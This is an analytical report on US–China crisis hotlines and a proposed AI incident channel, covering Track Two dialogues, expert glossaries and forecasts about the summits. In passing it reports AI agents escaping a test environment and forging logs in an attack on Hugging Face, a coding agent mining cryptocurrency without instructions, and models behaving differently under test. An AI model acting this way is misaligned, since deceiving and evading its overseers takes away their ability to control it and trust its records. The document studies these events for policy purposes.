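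The defence link failed again in February 2023. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Austin tried to call China's defence minister and got no answer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military communication, which Beijing had cut 15 months earlier. The two countries' top officers spoke by video the next month.

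The military memorandum promised in September 2026 would be one more agreement in this series. Freeman and McFarland note that Beijing often negotiates new crisis channels after a confrontation to repair relations. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it will answer a call in the next crisis.

### Why some channels get used

| Channel | What prompts a message | Who handles it | Record when tested |
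|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | Duty staff, who pass text to leaders | Used in 11 known Cold War episodes |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in treaties, or a voluntary notice | Watch officers, day and night | Carried the American message on 11 September 2001 |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could affect another country | Contacts available at any time | Nobody accepted responsibility for the 2017 release |
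| US–China presidential line, 1998 | A leader's decision | The two presidents | Answered in 1998, refused for days in 1999 |
| US–China defence link, 2008 | A senior official's decision | Defence ministers and top officers | Answered in 2020, refused in 2023 |

When a treaty lists the events that require a notice, standing junior staff can send one without asking for approval, and frequent notices keep them in practice. Sending a message is then routine and carries no political meaning. On the hotlines with China, a senior official has always had to decide whether to answer a call, so answering or refusing becomes a statement about the relationship.

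Good procedures help most when both governments already want the line to work. The 1963 US–Soviet hotline had no defined triggers and carried few messages apart from tests, but leaders still used it when they needed to. Both sides feared a nuclear war that might start within minutes, and neither routinely ignored the other's messages to show displeasure.

China's leaders have often seen more value in staying silent during a crisis than in talking, and the Carnegie Endowment describes a history of Chinese officials suspending crisis channels. Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons. Chinese leaders tend to think that hotlines with Washington encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Finally, officials below the top have little authority to talk to foreigners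 and could be accused of being under foreign influence if they did. Nobody replies until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days.

The cases also differ in who felt wronged. Beijing took the calls about India's nuclear tests and the 2020 election, when the caller had something it wanted to hear. It refused calls after the embassy bombing, the Hainan collision, Pelosi's visit and the balloon, all of which it blamed on Washington. There are only a few cases, and quiet successes are less likely to become public than failures. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has also repeatedly declined to use its hotline with the Philippines, though it notes exceptions to the pattern.

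China has agreed to routine notification with some partners. Agreements in 1996 and 1997 with Russia and three Central Asian countries provide for yearly exchanges of military data and four inspections a year, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. A 2009 agreement with Russia requires 24 hours' notice of missile launches, according to Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. Beijing has no such agreement with Washington, and this affected how much warning the United States got when a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the South Pacific on 6 July 2026. China gave Australia about 23 hours' notice and the United States and Japan only a few hours, according to Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*.

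In AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026), an American official complained that China's warning of a submarine missile test was late and lacked detail. In Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), China's defence ministry said the same warning showed openness. The two countries had not agreed on a deadline, so neither could show that the other was wrong. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, including the type of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. Bessent used the word "promptly" for AI alerts, which would leave room for the same dispute.

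### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear agreements depend on a government knowing what its own weapons are doing. On 11 September 2001 Armitage could describe the American alert accurately because the government had ordered it. In an AI accident a private company usually has to find out what happened first, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. The nuclear accident convention covers private operators, but nuclear plants are few, licensed and in fixed places, and regulators know them well. An AI model can run on rented computers in several countries at once.

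Missile launches are also visible, so governments can use satellites and radar to check a launch notice within minutes. Radiation monitors helped locate the 2017 release without Russia's cooperation. Governments have no comparable instrument for detecting an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. Investigators depend on computer logs, which agents can forge, so a government is less likely to be caught hiding an AI accident than firing a missile without warning.

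Accidents also differ in timing from most of the military activity reported through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which was planned or routine. No government can give 24 hours' notice of an accident. Notice rules like those for missile launches would better suit scheduled events, such as a large cyber exercise in which AI agents might touch foreign networks.

Chinese leaders may be more willing to use an AI channel than a military one. Beijing's complaint that hotlines encourage risk-taking is mainly about American ships and aircraft near its coast, and a warning about a runaway model does not legitimise their presence there. China could still suspend an AI channel over another dispute. It cut off civilian climate talks in 2022, and in May 2014 it left a joint cybersecurity working group after Washington indicted Chinese military hackers. American sanctions on Chinese companies for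 distillation could easily provoke the same response.

The worst case for the channel would be an American AI agent damaging a Chinese bank or power grid. Beijing would be the injured party, as it was after the Belgrade embassy bombing, and its leaders might refuse to talk for days. A written alert could still help during that time. Clinton could not apologise to Jiang directly until Jiang took his call, but a Chinese engineer could use a list of addresses to block without anyone in Beijing replying, as long as the office that received the alert passed it on.

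## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

Beijing cut off senior military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. American officials used Track Two dialogues, which think tanks and universities usually run, to discuss how to restart the talks. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, said the Americans floated ideas about how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss. They then "took it back into the formal channels" and negotiated the resumption that Biden and Xi agreed on at Woodside.

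American and Chinese experts have held private talks on AI since at least 2019. They have published glossaries, red lines and recommendations, some of which resemble what the two governments announced in September 2026.

### What private experts can do

Experts in unofficial, or Track Two, talks can raise ideas without committing their governments, which would have to deal with the response to a formal proposal. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says governments have "total deniability" about whatever these talks produce (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast). For an incident channel, this deniability would let Washington find out how Beijing would react to a duty to report accidents before deciding whether to ask for one.

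Experts also have more time than officials, who, as Edelman points out, can't sit through 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of every question.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that participants speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Organisers publish little, so most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from participants, who are likely to consider them worthwhile.

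Private talks can also continue when official ones stop. The two governments held no formal meeting on AI between May 2024 and September 2026. In that time, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University held at least three rounds of their dialogue on AI and security, bringing the total to 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Chinese side.

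### The dialogues active in 2026

The table below covers four dialogues whose organisers or participants have published something about them. Its sources are Xiao and colleagues for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks; a Tsinghua AIR news page, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), for the scientists' meetings; Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026); and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

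| Dialogue | Organisers | Participants | Latest meeting on record | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and international security (Track Two) | Brookings; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Security and technology experts | 14th round, by June 2026 | Separate glossaries and reports |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Safe AI Forum; Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Leading AI scientists and governance specialists from several countries | London, 17–19 April 2026 | A signed statement |
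| China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | The Chinese Communist Party's International Department; Asia Society | About 40 people, including Chinese officials, scholars and American business figures | Beijing, 25 August 2026 | A summary by the Party department |
| Digital economy (Track Two) | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, think tanks and industry | Beijing, 28–31 October 2025 | A consensus agreement |

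Only the Brookings–Tsinghua and IDAIS meetings are mainly about AI. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) reported that AI came up alongside political trust and trade at the August meeting in Beijing. The digital economy group discussed semiconductors, among other things.

Less is publicly known about other dialogues. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs talks on economics that also cover AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes Track Two dialogues, according to the biography published with Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Singer also wrote one of the better-known explanations of why the 2024 Geneva talks failed. Many of the analysts who publicly assess the official talks also take part in the unofficial ones, and they have some stake in both.

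Little is on record about unofficial dialogues in the weeks between the September and November summits. On 6 October Brookings held a discussion of what a first stage of AI talks might look like. One suggestion was that the two sides begin by discussing incidents already in the news, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The event was public and the speakers quoted all work for institutions in Washington, so it was not a Track Two dialogue.

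Foreign Minister Wang Yi's meeting on 23 October with John Thornton and Thomas Friedman was closer to Track 1.5, since it brought a serving official together with private visitors. Thornton had also attended the August dialogue in Beijing. Experts may well have met privately in those weeks too. Organisers often publish a result a month or more after a meeting, or never.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

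The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they could mean different things by the same word, so each team wrote a glossary. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), was published on 30 August 2024. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The experts took definitions from government documents where they found suitable ones, but the glossary's definitions have no official standing.

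At the 12th round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, the US and Chinese teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk, then each wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Parallel glossaries are easier to write than a joint one because neither side has to accept the other's definitions. They also show where the two sides differ, which a joint text would tend to hide.

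The Chinese and American teams defined even basic terms differently. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team defined a weapon as a combat instrument used to kill enemy forces directly, destroy their facilities or defend against attack. The American team used Pentagon definitions of "munition" and "equipment" instead of defining weapons in general.

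Several of the American definitions bear directly on what an incident channel might cover:

- **Loss of control:** people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because it deceives them, improves itself or makes copies of itself.
- **Out of control AI-powered military crisis:** a fault in a military AI system sets off a chain of events that governments can't stop quickly. Alternatively, a government uses such a system, on purpose or by accident, and neither side can be confident about what will escalate the crisis or whether the other side means to.
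- **Catastrophic risk:** the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a country's people, or makes at least half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable.

Under the wording of the American definition, OpenAI's delay in noticing the July attack on Hugging Face counts as loss of control only if the company was unable to oversee the agents. If its staff could have overseen them but failed to, the delay was an ordinary lapse. On the first day, a hotline officer would have trouble telling which of these had happened.

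The military definition describes the confusion that an emergency line is meant to clear up, but it would leave out the Hugging Face accident and every other civilian accident. The catastrophe threshold of 20% of the population is far too high to serve as a trigger, since in the United States that is nearly 70 million people.

After nearly seven years of talks, the experts could offer negotiators careful definitions of some kinds of incident, but the American glossary has no entry for "AI incident", the central term of the September agreement.

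### The scientists' statements

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started IDAIS in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). IDAIS includes people from countries other than the US and China. Unlike the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, it asks participants to sign a common text.

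At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists set out red lines for AI, including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. At a later meeting in Venice, they said developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross those lines. The forged logs in the Hugging Face attack look a lot like an attempt to deceive the agents' creators, but crossing a red line had no consequences because no authority had adopted them.

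The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (8 September 2024), also asked governments to prepare for emergencies. The scientists wanted experts and national safety authorities to "establish incident reporting and contingency plans", according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would coordinate the work and keep a list of proven safety practices up to date, a much larger undertaking than a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

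By the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists were more worried about criminals and terrorists. They expected that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities. They said "leading AI jurisdictions", particularly the United States and China, had a special responsibility for coordinating the response. Their next concern was biological attacks, and they wanted governments to require synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders.

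One of their recommendations comes close to incident response. The scientists said governments should work with industry to share "AI-enabled cyber threat indicators" (technical signs of an attack) so that they can detect and disrupt misuse together, and called cross-border arrangements essential for this. Such a system would run continuously and carry mostly routine data, so it would fit the "information exchange" in the October press reports better than the emergency channel in the September announcement.

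The London text goes further on testing. It recommends that governments and developers agree on thresholds of hacking ability above which a model must undergo tests, and possibly a delay, before release. A "legal compact" would make this binding. The scientists considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release. Two prominent Chinese scientists helped convene the meeting, which is notable because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Neither government accepted any such requirement in September.

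### Whom the participants speak for

Participants in Track Two meetings cannot commit their governments to anything. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the talks on economics, said such meetings give each side a "road map" of how the other may react, and can help governments gain time or prepare for new contacts. He told NPR that they work only with some government support on both sides, and that they cannot make up for a lack of leadership from the countries' leaders.

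American participants may also have less access than they used to. Ryan Hass, who works on the Brookings dialogue, helped run Xi's state visit to Washington under President Obama, and Beran served under Biden. They know well how the US government works, but that experience does not necessarily get them a hearing at Bessent's Treasury.

The people who attend are also those most inclined to think talking is worthwhile. Sacks hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" at these meetings. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who joins talks on military AI, has noticed Chinese participants becoming more willing to discuss risks even though they feel behind. Both may be right about the participants, but officials who regard AI cooperation as an American trick to slow China down, or a Chinese trick to get better chips, are less likely to attend. NPR also found that the two sides had different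 worries. The Americans talked about cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese were thinking about the stability of their political system and about making their own hardware.

Chinese participants are usually closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. Tsinghua is a state university, and Fu Ying, who founded its security centre, is a former vice foreign minister. The Communist Party co-hosts the Track 1.5 talks. An American who hears a new idea from a Tsinghua scholar can't easily tell whether it is the scholar's own or one that the Chinese government wants to test.

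Some of the published work stays close to the official Chinese line. In an essay in the June collection, Xiao Qian of CISS says Beijing has repeatedly shown that it is open to dialogue, and asks Washington for "a shift in mindset". But a commentary on the Tsinghua CISS website complained that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the official AI dialogue, and that this left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

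Chinese experts' close ties to the state make them less independent, but also more useful in these dialogues. If Beijing pays attention to what its scholars report back, an American idea has a better chance of reaching someone with power. Kyle Chan of Brookings said on 6 October that there was still no substitute for an official dialogue, and that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can properly engage.

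### Whether the talks shape policy

Organisers and participants often say that Track Two (unofficial) dialogues influence policy. Brookings, for example, describes them on its web page for the podcast as playing an important role in shaping policy discussions. That claim is modest and probably true, but claims about particular agreements are easier to check.

Beran's account of the military talks is the best evidence of the dialogues' influence, because she was the official who used them and can say what she did with the answers. She has since been chosen to lead the National Committee, which runs its own Track Two talks, so she has a reason to speak well of them. She also describes a government using experts as messengers, with ideas that started with officials, went through the experts and came back. Her account shows that Track Two can help officials negotiate, but not that experts gave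 them the policy.

Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told NPR that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. The timing is consistent with his claim, since Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and security for five years by then. Shanahan also knows the military talks from the inside, but he doesn't identify a proposal from a private meeting that was included in the leaders' text.

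The American glossary defines "meaningful human control" over weapons as requiring that operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and tested equipment. This definition seems to have been in the first edition, published eleven weeks before the leaders met in Lima, where they promised "human control" without defining it. The experts may have persuaded both governments that the subject was safe to discuss, which would be an achievement, but they don't appear to have supplied the language.

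The unofficial dialogues are harder to credit with the official AI talks in Geneva. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for that meeting. Hass, who has taken part in the dialogue throughout, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic". In his view, the two sides had done too little diplomatic preparation and arrived with different ideas of the agenda. If the experts did lay the groundwork, it helped bring the two governments together but gave them little to agree on. Hass adds that the unofficial talks progress unevenly, with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing, so one bad official meeting does not prove that the earlier work was wasted.

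#### Tracing the September announcements

In her essay, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao recommended that the two countries "strengthen communication channels regarding major AI incidents". In September, the Chinese government agreed to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The wording is very similar, and Xiao could plausibly have reached both governments through Tsinghua's official contacts and her American counterparts.

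That still isn't evidence that her proposal led to the channel. Officials were already discussing an emergency line for AI in May, according to the Los Angeles Times, so Xiao could equally have been reflecting their thinking or shaping it. Christian Ruhl had proposed an AI hotline in 2024 without needing a Track Two dialogue, and the two countries had set up a cyber hotline in 2015. "Communication channel" and "incident" are also terms almost any diplomat would use.

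The Venice statement is an even weaker candidate. It proposed reporting incidents through an international body two years before the September announcement, but the US and Chinese governments chose a private line between themselves.

Bessent's later interest in comparing tests of advanced models also followed earlier proposals. Xiao had recommended joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, and the London scientists had asked the leading AI countries to develop their own ability to test models for dangerous skills. But American officials had their own reasons to raise the subject. CAISI was already testing frontier models, and testing methods were one of the few topics Bessent could offer to discuss without involving chips or sanctions.

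The concern about "non-state actors" also appeared both inside and outside government in the spring of 2026. The London scientists centred their April statement on it, and in May Bessent gave it as a reason for talking to Beijing. Edelman says both sides in the Brookings dialogue had long worried about terrorists getting hold of AI. But Claude Mythos had just appeared, and anyone thinking about the subject that spring would probably have reached the same conclusion.

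## Why analysts expected much or little from Shenzhen

Some experts in the unofficial dialogues also publicly forecast what the official talks would produce. Most forecasters were sceptical, but about different things. Some doubted that Trump and Xi would agree on anything about AI, others expected an announcement with little in it, and a few thought an incident channel would fail in a crisis. These forecasts have to be judged separately, because the published texts show whether the leaders announced something and how detailed it was, but only an emergency can show whether Beijing or Washington will answer the other's call.

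### What the forecasters predicted

In the headlines, "no deal" usually meant no agreement to slow AI development. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI agreement. In mid-September, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) predicted that they would not agree to slow down, because both had already rejected the idea. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely, but saw possible room for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line. None of this ruled out the leaders agreeing on a channel.

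Other forecasts from September were gloomier. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (20 September 2026) quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, who was "not that optimistic" about progress beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two sides might take separate steps on safety after the Washington summit and possibly share more information. But he thought concrete joint steps, including the working group of technically qualified officials that Washington wanted, were unlikely and "might also need some accident or crisis".

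The next day the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, published its fellows' predictions in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Allison expected "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". Elly Rostoum did not expect real collaboration, pointing out that little remained of the cyber agreement the two countries had reached in the mid-2010s.

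Jiang and the CEPA fellows wrote about the Washington summit, so their forecasts can be compared with what the two governments published on 25 and 26 September. The forecasts were slightly too pessimistic, because a dialogue and a promised channel come close to Allison's best case and go further than a statement of principles. The published texts include no joint working group, as Jiang predicted, and his doubts about concrete steps would be more justified if the channel never opened.

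Once both governments had promised a channel, doubts shifted to whether it would work. In *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave separate verdicts on the summit on 30 September. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thought the notification mechanism "unlikely to be useful" because China struggles to share information and communicate during crises. He expected the dialogue, at most, to help each country better understand the other's position on AI safety.

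Before the summit, Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification system, but he too questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also expected it to change little about their competition.

In October some experts described what the talks could realistically achieve. At the Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two worthwhile results for the November talks: turning them into a "structured ongoing dialogue", and finding a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for both and thought them feasible. James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, ruled out treating AI as an arms control problem for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and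 lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. The account comes from China Daily, a state newspaper with a reason to emphasise practical cooperation, but its inclusion of Lewis's answer suggests that it did not leave out the doubts.

| Forecaster | An announcement? | With much in it? | Useful in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, 20 September | Perhaps a statement of principles | No | No forecast |
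| Allison, 21 September | A hotline, working group or framework at best | No | No forecast |
| Harjani, 21 September | Within easy reach | Little effect on competition | Doubtful |
| Bresnick, 30 September | Washington had already produced one | "Little progress" | Unlikely |
| Chan, 6 October | A regular dialogue and a way to communicate were feasible | Limited at first | No forecast |

### The case for expecting little

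#### Neither side will show a rival its weaknesses

Reporting an AI accident to a rival exposes weaknesses, and Beijing may be especially reluctant to report one to Washington. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States in areas where it thinks it is behind. Its officials also see the United States as the main source of threats to AI safety.

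Chan proposes "selective sharing", which would start small and grow without the two sides first negotiating what each must disclose. Discussing a published accident such as the Hugging Face attack would reveal almost nothing new, but it would give officials practice in talking about accidents. However, discussing public information is a poor test of whether they would volunteer a secret.

Sheehan suggested subjects where both sides could learn something useful without accepting binding limits, such as how to build a sandbox that a model cannot escape and how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. A government could describe a better way to contain agents without revealing how capable its own agents are.

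China may also feel that it has narrowed the gap with the United States. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of ability, but if Beijing believes the figures, it has less reason to avoid discussing AI.

#### Competition and chip controls leave nothing to trade

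Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Negotiators usually overcome such problems by trading concessions, and Beijing has most often asked for easier access to American chips. By one estimate, China has a seventh of America's computing power. Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks, and they were still in dispute when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

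This argument is stronger against an ambitious agreement than against an incident channel. A channel requires little and limits nobody's research, so neither side needs large concessions to accept one. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an adviser to China's government as saying that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese labs have released so many impressive models since April. The September texts, which contain no concession on chips, are consistent with this. But a government that signs up because little is required of it may also put little effort into making the channel work.

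#### The distillation accusations poisoned the talks

On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract data from American models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness".

Beijing rejected the accusation as "groundless", Lim and Kok reported. China's commerce ministry also defended distillation as standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised Chinese labs. These answers are compatible, since a government can defend a practice in general while denying that its companies did anything malicious, but they left the two sides without agreed facts to discuss.

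On 10 September Anthropic alleged that some Chinese labs had routed users to its Claude model and captured the exchanges as training data. It said some of those users came from China's armed forces and defence companies and had entered sensitive surveillance data and weapons plans. If so, Chinese military secrets had ended up in an American company's systems, which would be unlikely to make Beijing more willing to share information about its AI.

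According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, bolder hopes faded on 8 September. The separate AI talks that American officials had wanted before Xi's visit never took place. The accusations may have contributed, but the talks had already been delayed many times.

The talks continued despite the accusations. Bessent met He Lifeng 12 days later, and within another week both governments had promised a channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides had committed to keep talking. Chen thought they could take up distillation later.

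The dispute could do more harm once a channel exists. The FBI and the NSA would probably help assess any Chinese warning about a cyber incident, and a Chinese lab would know that the two agencies had accused it or its competitors of theft.

#### Trump did not want guardrails

Trump wrote on social media on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Bresnick concluded that binding mutual rules were not an option because both governments opposed a slowdown.

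That was a good reason to expect no slowdown, but a channel does not restrict what companies build, so it isn't a guardrail in Trump's sense. Some opponents of regulation supported one. In May *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington free-market think tank R Street, backed crisis channels and talks on military AI on the grounds that neither would constrain American development. R Street did worry about where the talks might lead, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons had also begun with talks.

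Trump agreed to the channel less than two weeks after his post, and by November he was telling CBS that he did not mind guardrails. His dislike of regulation is a bigger problem for how well the channel would work than it was for getting his agreement. A federal law requiring developers to report accidents would give Washington more information to pass on, but it would also be a form of regulation.

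#### The companies were missing

Lim and Kok identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a key weakness of the American proposal. Harjani expected companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever their governments agreed. Without the companies' help, American and Chinese officials would have little to tell each other.

The newsletter ChinaTalk recommends that the two governments bring in outside AI safety experts to fill gaps in their knowledge. Shortly before the Washington summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News. The request was not explicitly addressed to AI developers, who would often have the most to report.

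Companies might not have to join the talks with China, because each government could collect reports from its own developers and decide what to pass on. The absence of companies in September was therefore little reason to expect no announcement in Shenzhen, though it was a much stronger reason to doubt that the channel would carry timely warnings.

#### A vague channel lets both sides claim progress

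Leaders can get credit for a channel on the day they announce it, even if no one ever uses it. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, called the whole September summit "pageantry and procrastination". Before that summit, Lewis had argued that Xi wanted to reassert China's standing as America's peer and to win concessions while giving up as little as possible. An AI dialogue between the two countries helps reassert that standing even if the meetings achieve nothing.

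The best defence of vagueness is that negotiators might have reached no agreement if they had insisted in September on defining an AI incident. Chan's piecemeal approach also depends on starting before the details are ready.

That defence weakens with time, however. Godek and Elmgren studied earlier arrangements, including a US–China agreement for regular military talks on safety at sea, and found that these dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. A channel for undefined "incidents" does not yet have a narrow scope. By Shenzhen, the two governments would have had eight weeks to name the offices at each end, set an opening date or give an example of a reportable incident. Any one of these would have been evidence that the channel was not only for show.

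### The case for expecting more

#### Shared vulnerability can replace trust

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in September that a notification system requires only that the two countries accept that they share vulnerabilities. He thought it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. Emily Otto of CEPA argued that the difficulty of controlling advanced AI gave the two countries common ground. She said either government would try frantically to stop a system that began to improve itself and pursued badly worded instructions to a disastrous end.

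They argue from self-interest. An American bank and a Chinese bank may run the same software, and a criminal with a powerful AI model could attack both. Either government might therefore want to hear about an attack on the other country's bank, however much it dislikes the government reporting it.

George Chen disagreed about trust, telling Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built." The two views partly concern different stages. As Sun suggests, setting up a line requires little more than two offices and a procedure, but a government needs at least some confidence in its rival's honesty to believe an alarming message in the first hour of a crisis.

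*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), by Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes on development that are meant to work without trust. This is much more ambitious than a hotline. A country that stops development while its rival continues could fall behind, so it would need confidence that the other side had stopped too, while a country that sends a warning gives up only some information. The failure to agree on brakes is therefore weak evidence that a hotline would fail.

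#### Washington would learn about Chinese AI

Former US officials argued instead that a dialogue would serve American national security even if it produced nothing else, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They made this argument in July, when the two governments had agreed in principle to talk but had not yet met.

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described talking with China as "self-preservation". At an Asia Society event in San Francisco, she said Washington learns from meetings where Chinese AI is going, how China is getting there and what has succeeded or failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

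Chu's argument may have appealed to an administration that wanted above all to win the AI race, but it also justifies Chinese caution. If American officials value the talks because they might expose weaknesses the US could exploit, Beijing has good reason to send people who will reveal as little as possible.

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, as complaining that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Washington would learn much less from delegates who read out prepared points. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thought China might be ready to create a Communist Party "leading group" on AI, a committee that makes decisions across several agencies. That could make it clearer to American officials whom to negotiate with,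 though it would not necessarily make Chinese delegates more candid.

#### Both leaderships had changed how they talk about risk

In Washington in September, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reported that a Chinese internet regulator raised the danger of "extreme loss of control" in September. OpenAI had just disclosed a mass escape of agents from one of its tests.

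Incidents at home gave Beijing reason to worry about runaway AI, even if it did not believe American warnings. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. In March 2026 the Chinese government warned that a popular AI agent could leak data and banned state workers from using it.

In November the stronger language appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

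The essay is better evidence of what the Party now lets its publications say than of what Chinese officials would do in an emergency. If Beijing takes loss of control seriously, it might respond with domestic rules or through international bodies where it has more influence than Washington. In July, China and 28 other countries formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

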